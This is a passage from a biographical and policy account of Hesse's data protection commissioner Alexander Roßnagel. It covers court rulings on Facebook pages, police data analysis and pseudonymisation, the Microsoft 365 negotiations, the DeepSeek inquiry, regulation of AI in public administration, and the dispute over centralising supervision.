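This applies privacy by design to an existing product. Nobody has to judge how far American intelligence services can be trusted, because there should be little data for them to obtain. It also let the universities keep a tool that worked. The arrangement is more complicated, however, which a university with a computing centre can manage but a primary school cannot. Some of the legal pressure disappeared in July 2023, when the European Commission adopted a new decision permitting transfers to certified American companies, after the United States had changed its rules on surveillance and complaints. Rebuilding a Zoom service to comply with Schrems II was still better than waiting for this decision, since the Court had already annulled two earlier ones and a technical safeguard would still work if it annulled a third.

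Roßnagel could act far more easily against a school that used a service than against the company that sold it. Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its European headquarters leads the supervision of its cross-border business. Roßnagel wrote that it was often frustrating to watch "helplessly" while the authority responsible for global technology companies failed to enforce rules that all the European authorities had agreed on.

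### Facebook pages and police software

Public bodies with Facebook pages face the same asymmetry. The European Court of Justice ruled in June 2018 that whoever runs such a page is jointly responsible with Facebook for processing its visitors' data. A town that announces its summer festival on Facebook therefore shares responsibility for tracking that it cannot inspect or switch off.

According to HBDI, this judgment raised the question of joint responsibility whenever two organisations cooperated on an IT system, and nobody had found a dividing line that everyone accepted. In March 2022 the Data Protection Conference, the joint body of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, agreed that its members should press public bodies to close their pages unless they could show that they complied with the law.

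Public bodies replied that they had to reach citizens on the platforms citizens used, and many stayed. The Landtag's press release on the data protection anniversary that October, *Feierlicher Festakt im Hessischen Landtag* (2022), links to its press office's pages on Facebook and the decentralized network Mastodon. Roßnagel's authority gives only a Mastodon address in its 2023 edition of the act.

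Roßnagel wrote in his report for 2021 that even if the German authorities laboriously agreed on a reading of the law, a court of first or second instance might disagree, and a higher court could take years to settle the matter. In July 2025 the administrative court in Cologne disagreed with the authorities in a case about the federal government's Facebook page. It ruled that the government could keep the page and was not jointly responsible with Facebook's parent company for the cookies placed on visitors' devices.

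The Hessian police had used hessenDATA, software supplied by the American company Palantir, since 2017 to search and connect data from separate police databases. The legal problem lay in the section of the state's police act that authorised such analysis. HBDI notes that the police act takes precedence over the general data protection rules for the police, which makes those rules much less relevant in practice. A Commissioner is also bound by statute and can examine how officers use a power, but only a court can strike it down.

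On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court did so. It accepted that the police may analyse stored data automatically, but held that such analysis is a separate intrusion on informational self-determination, because combining the data can produce new knowledge about people, including those who have done nothing to attract attention. The Hessian provision allowed such analysis to prevent serious crimes without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. The court left the provision in force, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest so that the Landtag could replace it.

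The Court measured the intrusion by the kind and amount of data and the method of analysis, and the legislature can limit both. A narrow tool may therefore be lawful in situations where a powerful one is not. This is much like the regulation of technical functions that Roßnagel had proposed as an alternative to strict technology neutrality. He was presumably less pleased with the timing, as the police had by then been using the software for more than five years.

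### Fifty years on

On 6 October 2022 Roßnagel gave the closing speech at a ceremony in the Landtag, delayed two years by the pandemic, to mark fifty years of data protection in Hesse. Roßnagel (2022), in *Festakt „50 Jahre Datenschutz in Hessen“*, compared his work with that of Birkelbach, the first Commissioner. Birkelbach had dealt with punch cards and magnetic tapes, and most of the state's data processing took place in one central office and five regional centres. By 2022 everyone in the room carried more computing capacity in their pocket than a large machine hall had once held, and Roßnagel's staff dealt with video conferencing, social media, surveillance cameras and electronic administration.

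In 1970 the Landtag was worried about the state. Roßnagel thought the risks to self-determination now came mainly from private parties, ranging from nosy neighbours to global corporations, who could use personal data to predict and influence behaviour.

At the ceremony, Kristina Sinemus, Hesse's minister for digital strategy, asked for a good balance between the benefits of digitalisation and data protection. Roßnagel also speaks of balance, and in his introduction to the Hessian act he rejects any absolute right over one's data. In his speech, however, he emphasised that freedom and democracy require information technology to be contained, and that only legal guardrails and suitable design can make sure that people live better with it than without it.

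Roßnagel was more cautious about forecasts than he had been in the 1980s. He said nobody could foresee the next fifty years, but existing plans allowed some predictions and current research allowed some guesses. One of his guesses, made eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, was that people would talk to artificial intelligence when they contacted a public office or a company. He thought the important question would be whether such systems prepared decisions for humans or made the decisions themselves.

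In the speech he said that supervision had recognition and resources, but his annual report for 2021 describes more difficulties. The number of fines had risen from 2 to 29 in a year, and more companies and complainants were going to court. The authority could keep up with complaints only by handling them more efficiently, but this annoyed complainants, who might then sue and add to the workload. It also became harder to give open-minded advice, because the person asking could soon be the opponent in a lawsuit.

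Roßnagel responded in part by working more closely with the other German authorities. Germany is the only EU country with a federal system of data protection supervision, but it has one vote on the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities settle disputes about the GDPR, so the German authorities must first agree among themselves. Roßnagel also thought they could stand up to powerful companies only by acting together. By 2021 their Data Protection Conference had added a weekly meeting to its regular sessions. He chaired the conference from 16 May to 31 December 2024 (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2024).

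## Microsoft 365, artificial intelligence and a rising caseload, 2025 and 2026

Soon after Roßnagel's turn as chairman ended, his own authority received more work than it could handle. Complaints rose by 58 per cent, from 3,839 in 2024 to 6,070 in 2025. Reported data breaches rose from 2,141 to 2,730, the highest number so far, while the number of staff stayed the same. These figures come from his annual report for 2025, HBDI's *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Achter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2025), which he signed on 28 February 2026. The rise in complaints looks less steep over a longer period, since his slides of April 2022 listed 5,179, though he may have counted differently then.

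In the report, Roßnagel takes the increase as a sign that people care more about their rights. In the Landtag in December 2025, he suspected that the main reason was that more and more people were using chatbots to write their complaints, according to Hessischer Landtag's *Plenarprotokoll 21/56* (2025). Both explanations may be true, but neither explains why half of the additional complaints concerned credit agencies. Complaints about these agencies rose from 503 to 1,613. Several courts were deciding that year how long the agencies may store data, which may have prompted many people to complain.

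Chatbots also affect the quality of complaints. After one large data breach, the authority received 30 complaints, some of which had an unusually neat structure and cited many legal provisions. Some of these texts misdescribed the authority's job, and the complainants who relied on them were unsuccessful.

Roßnagel considers it unavoidable that his staff will rank cases by how much the fundamental rights at stake need protection, and that people will wait longer. He still promises to look into every complaint, so the ranking affects how soon and how thoroughly each one is handled. Disputes between private individuals are likely to be affected most. In one such case, someone posted a photo of their own leg, tattooed with portraits of two relatives, and the surviving relative complained. In most of these disputes, the authority points out any breach, warns against repeating it and gives advice.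 It reserves longer investigations for persistent offenders and organisations that affect many people.

Formal enforcement hardly grew in 2025. The authority issued 124 orders, nine more than in 2024, and 47 of them were fines, the same number as the year before. Roßnagel attributes this to most organisations correcting a fault as soon as his staff point it out. That is plausible, but the figures would be much the same if his staff had no time to issue more orders.

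### Microsoft 365

An office under this much pressure gains most from changes that affect thousands of organisations at once, and Roßnagel spent sixteen months trying to get Microsoft to make such changes.

Microsoft 365 is a package of office software that Microsoft runs as a cloud service. Under the GDPR, the customer is the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and Microsoft is the processor, which acts on the customer's instructions. The two need a contract that meets certain legal requirements, and Microsoft uses a standard text for this, the Data Protection Addendum.

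In November 2022 the Data Protection Conference found that customers could not rely on Microsoft's addendum from that September to prove that their use of Microsoft 365 was lawful. Roßnagel passed this joint finding on to Hessian companies and public bodies, urged them to demand changes and opened proceedings against several of them. He admits that this caused great uncertainty, because the customers were answerable for a contract they had not written. In July 2024 he began his own negotiations with Microsoft. They grew out of his advice to Hesse's digital ministry on Teams, which he had once wanted removed from schools. In 2025 he extended the talks to all of Microsoft 365.

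He took the conference's seven objections as his standard. HBDI gives the following reasons for the new assessment:

| Objection of the Data Protection Conference, 2022 | Roßnagel's assessment, 2025 |
|---|---|
| The addendum did not clearly describe the data, the people concerned or the purposes. | Microsoft has published more information and revised the addendum for public bodies. |
| Microsoft reserved vague rights to use data for its own business. | Microsoft uses only log and diagnostic data, in anonymised and aggregated form, and leaves content alone. |
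| Microsoft could process or disclose data without the customer's instructions. | Microsoft has committed itself to documented instructions and to the GDPR's rules on disclosure. |
| Microsoft did not promise the security measures that the GDPR requires. | Microsoft now promises them in full. |
| The rules on returning and deleting data were inadequate. | Microsoft offers a deletion process, and customers can delete data sooner themselves. |
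| Microsoft did not announce every change of subcontractor. | Microsoft posts the details online one or six months ahead and informs customers. |
| Microsoft sent data unlawfully to the United States and other countries. | Microsoft processes almost all data in the European Economic Area, and European Commission decisions and standard contract clauses cover the rest. |

In a 137-page report published on 15 November 2025, Roßnagel concluded that organisations in Hesse can use Microsoft 365 lawfully if they follow his recommendations. They must document the purpose and legal basis of their processing, check each service they want to use, and configure it properly. They must also set deletion periods and keep reviewing subcontractors and transfers abroad.

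The answers that rest on Microsoft's binding contractual promises are stronger than the one on its own use of data, which depends largely on what the company told Roßnagel. He did not technically examine any individual service, which is a weakness in the work of a regulator who wants the law built into technology. He acknowledges that his report does not replace an examination of each case, but he leaves that examination to the customers, and a small town can hardly find out what happens on Microsoft's servers.

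The answer on transfers abroad depends partly on the Commission's 2023 decision on the United States, which the EU's General Court upheld in 2025. If the Court of Justice annulled it, the damage would be smaller than in 2020, because most of the data now stay in Europe.

Oliver Stirböck of the liberal FDP complained to the Landtag that Microsoft 365 did not comply with the GDPR without additional measures, and that Germany had strict rules but no independent alternatives. Roßnagel largely agrees. He warns that a digital strategy based only on cloud services from outside Europe carries considerable risks for the state and society, even where the contract meets the legal minimum.

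The case also supports his old demand for duties on manufacturers. Microsoft now supplies a kit that helps customers write their data protection documents, so one company does work that many customers would otherwise do separately and with less knowledge of the system. Roßnagel wants the law to require this kind of help. On 12 December 2025 the Data Protection Conference passed a resolution calling for the GDPR reform to make IT manufacturers responsible, much as he had argued in 2011.

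### DeepSeek and dependence on foreign systems

Roßnagel sees two disadvantages in Hesse's dependence on American and Chinese technology. Most of these systems do not comply with the GDPR, so the organisations that use them cannot comply either. The dependence also lets other states press Europe not to regulate their companies. He expects artificial intelligence to make both problems worse, and recommends using alternatives wherever they exist.

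In February 2025 Roßnagel and six other state commissioners opened a joint inquiry into DeepSeek, a Chinese company that offers a chatbot. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, but the GDPR applied because the company offered its app in German to people in Germany. The regulation also required DeepSeek to name a representative in the EU, which it did only after the inquiry began.

The commissioners' main concern was that DeepSeek stored users' questions, chat histories and uploaded files on servers in China, where the authorities have extensive access to such data and users have no effective legal remedy. Schrems II applied the same reasoning to the United States. In May the commissioners asked DeepSeek to either withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop the transfers or meet the legal conditions for them. When the company did none of these things, the Berlin commissioner reported the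 app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. DeepSeek had not complied by the time of Roßnagel's annual report. In the meantime, Roßnagel published advice for people in Hesse on using AI applications from outside the EU.

Microsoft had a reason to negotiate because the Commissioner can supervise many of its customers in Hesse. He had no comparable leverage over DeepSeek, so the commissioners had to turn to the app stores.

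### A law for AI in public offices

In 2025 a Landtag committee held a hearing on a bill by the Greens to regulate AI in Hesse's public administration. Roßnagel thought such rules were necessary. The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, deals with AI as a product but does not settle whether a public office should use that product for a particular task.

The GDPR applies to AI but fits it badly. It requires organisations to process as little personal data as possible, whereas language models learn from huge amounts of text. It gives people a right to have their data corrected or deleted, but nobody can simply look up one person's data in a neural network and remove it. The law also has a gap that affects only the state. A company that trains a model on personal data may be able to rely on its legitimate interests, but authorities carrying out official tasks cannot, so they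 need a statute that permits the training.

Roßnagel proposed that the law should allow authorities to train and use AI, with exceptions for areas such as policing and domestic intelligence. He said authorities should anonymise or pseudonymise data first, and use personal data only if the system would otherwise not work or would take disproportionate effort. A machine could decide a case alone where the law leaves the authority no discretion. He also suggested considering a rule from Schleswig-Holstein that gives people a month to demand human review of such a decision. This was a fairly permissive answer to the question he had asked in his 2022 speech, whether AI would prepare decisions or make them.

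These proposals arguably conflict with Roßnagel's own warning in 1986 that the law adapts to a new technology and that people then no longer notice what they have lost. He now wanted the legislature to settle how rights to correction and deletion could work within the limits of AI, which is an adaptation of this kind. In his defence, authorities were already using AI based on uncertain readings of existing law, and parliament could set conditions only by legislating.

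The committee's majority rejected the bill, but Roßnagel continued to recommend specific rules. Hamburg had already passed some, and the government of Baden-Württemberg had adopted a draft. The Data Protection Conference also called in December 2025 for changes to the GDPR to deal with AI, but the detailed proposals for a Hessian law are Roßnagel's own.

### Answers from an authority's own documents

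Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) connects a language model to a collection of documents, such as an authority's own files. This design can ease part of the conflict over correction and deletion. Roßnagel's staff contributed to the joint guidance on RAG that the Data Protection Conference published in October 2025.

When an official asks such a system about parking permits, it turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning, and compares it with the vectors of passages from the documents. It selects the passages whose vectors are closest, adds them to the question and passes everything to the language model, which writes the answer. The system can therefore find a relevant passage even if it shares hardly any words with the question.

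Because most of the facts come from the documents, an authority may be able to use a smaller model on its own computers. A small model needs less training data and memorises less of it. If a document contains a mistake about someone, staff can correct or delete it in the document. But this does not affect personal data that the model absorbed in training, or make unlawful training lawful. Authorities may also need filters and other safeguards.

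Roßnagel also argues in his report that a small European model, combined with local documents, would make offices less dependent on American and Chinese companies. The Hessian administration was testing an AI system with RAG functions, and his authority used it to help write that chapter.

### Pseudonymised data

Developers can also replace names with codes before using data. The European Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025 that whether the GDPR still applies depends on who can reverse the process.

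The case concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks. It had asked creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to submit their claims, replaced their names with random 33-digit numbers and sent the documents to the accounting firm Deloitte for assessment. Deloitte could not identify the creditors. The board considered the data anonymous and did not tell the creditors about the transfer. The European Data Protection Supervisor reprimanded it for failing to inform them.

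The Court held that pseudonymised data are personal for an organisation if it can identify the people with the means available to it. The fact that somebody else holds the key is not enough on its own. The same file can therefore be personal data for the board and anonymous for Deloitte. It becomes personal again if Deloitte passes it to someone who can identify the creditors. The board should still have told the creditors about possible recipients, because the data were personal when it collected them.

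Roßnagel welcomed the ruling. The HBDI cites his 2024 article in the journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit* to support the point that the facts of the case are decisive, not a general theory of anonymity. He expects the ruling to make research and AI development considerably easier.

The Green politician Torsten Leveringhaus warned the Landtag about a similar idea in the European Commission's plans to reform the GDPR. He said companies, including Chinese or Russian ones, could keep and sell profiles of people as long as nobody could prove that the companies were able to identify those people. The ruling partly addresses this concern, since the data are protected again once they reach someone who can identify the people. But a regulator would first have to find out whether a distant company can do so, and the DeepSeek inquiry suggests that this would be hard.

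### Face recognition in Frankfurt

Since July 2025 the Frankfurt police have been testing real-time biometric identification in the district around the main station. Hesse's police act allows them to search camera images for people who pose a terrorist threat, for missing persons and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. A judge must authorise each search. In an emergency the police can start without a judge, but they must apply for confirmation within 24 hours.

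The police had to consult Roßnagel about the pilot project. He found no fundamental obstacle, but commented on issues including the assessment of risks to fundamental rights, the signs informing passers-by, access to the data and their deletion. He stressed that his opinion covered only the pilot. Before any regular use, the police would have to identify the open legal questions systematically, answer them and evaluate the results. This resembles the advance testing he had called for in the 1980s, except that the police are testing the system on real passers-by.

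His influence on individual searches is small because judges authorise them. He had been more critical of the police act itself. Markus Fuchs of the far-right AfD recalled in the Landtag that Roßnagel had criticised the act in his report for 2024, saying that its blanket inclusion of this technology did not fit the seriousness of the intrusion. Roßnagel did not withdraw that criticism by approving the pilot, since he was advising on the use of a power that parliament had by then granted. In 2025 he also began to examine how the police use hessenDATA, but the work was too complex to finish that year.

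### Who should supervise?

Under the AI Act, data protection authorities supervise high-risk AI systems in law enforcement, elections, border control and the administration of justice. The German government's bill to implement the act instead gave this task to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates markets such as telecommunications. Roßnagel objected that the data protection authorities would still have to check how such systems use personal data, so two authorities would examine the same police software. The Data Protection Conference also issued a joint statement on the bill in October 2025.

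The government could reply that a single agency for all AI systems would be simpler for the companies that make them. Roßnagel's point is stronger for the police forces and courts that use the systems, because they would have to answer to two supervisors.

He had a similar dispute with the government over the Data Act, an EU regulation on data from connected products such as cars and household appliances. Under the government's draft, he would decide whether a manufacturer may collect personal data from a device. The federal data protection commissioner would consult the Federal Network Agency and then decide whether the user can demand the data. Roßnagel would again be responsible for overseeing what the user did with the data.

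The larger dispute was about his own office. In April 2025 the parties of the new federal coalition agreed to aim to concentrate data protection supervision under the federal commissioner, and in December the federal and state governments set the end of 2027 as the deadline for a reform. The plans concern the supervision of private companies.

Roßnagel says that 99.3 per cent of German companies are small or medium-sized, and that most of these prefer a nearby authority that knows local conditions. The state authorities handle about 70,000 private-sector cases a year. He estimates that the federal commissioner would need about 900 posts instead of 430 to take these over. He adds that political or commercial pressure on a single authority could then weaken data protection throughout the country.

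Roßnagel and two colleagues presented the state authorities' counterproposal in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in July 2025. A company operating in several states would deal with only one authority. One authority could examine a system on behalf of all the others, and the Data Protection Conference would gain a statutory power to make binding decisions by majority vote. The federal commissioner would handle companies without an office in Europe.

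Roßnagel could point to a successful trial in which a group of four authorities, under his leadership, advised 14 states on the tender for a payment card for asylum seekers that they were introducing jointly. The states adopted nearly all of the group's suggestions, and the other ten authorities could rely on its assessment.

The Microsoft case is more awkward for him because it looks like a good argument for doing such work centrally. One state authority negotiated with a global company for sixteen months, and the result applies only in Hesse, though other authorities may follow it. The counterproposal contains a partial concession to centralisation, since it would make the federal commissioner solely responsible for advising providers of widely used data services on privacy by design. The Bundestag elected Moritz Hennemann as the new federal commissioner on 25 June 2026, the industry association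 Bitkom (2026) reported.

### The Landtag's view, and the end of the first term

On 10 December 2025 the Landtag debated Roßnagel's report for 2024. He chose to speak mainly about advice and less about fines. His authority had given written advice 1,171 times in 2024 and imposed 47 fines totalling 545,000 euros.

Speakers from all five parties thanked him, but for different reasons. Cirsten Kunz-Strueder of the Social Democrats called him a *Möglichmacher*, someone who makes things possible. Stirböck said the Microsoft talks had shown that cooperation works better than confrontation, but complained that the GDPR was made for conventional computing and does not suit AI. Leveringhaus suggested more staff for the authority, but no other speaker took up the idea.

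The disagreements were mostly about the police. Kim-Sarah Speer of the Christian Democrats, the largest governing party, warned that data protection must not end up protecting offenders, and defended police body cameras in homes, saying they help victims of domestic violence. Stirböck answered that data protection protects citizens. Interior Minister Roman Poseck praised Roßnagel's independence and expertise, but insisted that security must come first when the police use face recognition to find missing people or prevent terrorism.

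Fuchs used the report to attack the government, claiming that it had ignored most of the Commissioner's objections to the new police act. But Kunz-Strueder quoted Roßnagel's statement in the same report that his criticism of the police and domestic intelligence bills had largely led to changes. Roßnagel told the Landtag that his recommendations on legislation were mostly adopted, although he and the interior ministry had not always agreed.

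Roßnagel's first five years as Commissioner ended on 28 February 2026, the day he signed his report for 2025, but he remained in office. The Hessischer Landtag's *Beschlussprotokoll* (2026) lists him as Commissioner at a meeting of the digital committee on 12 May, and an organisation chart from HBDI (2026) shows him heading the authority on 20 August.
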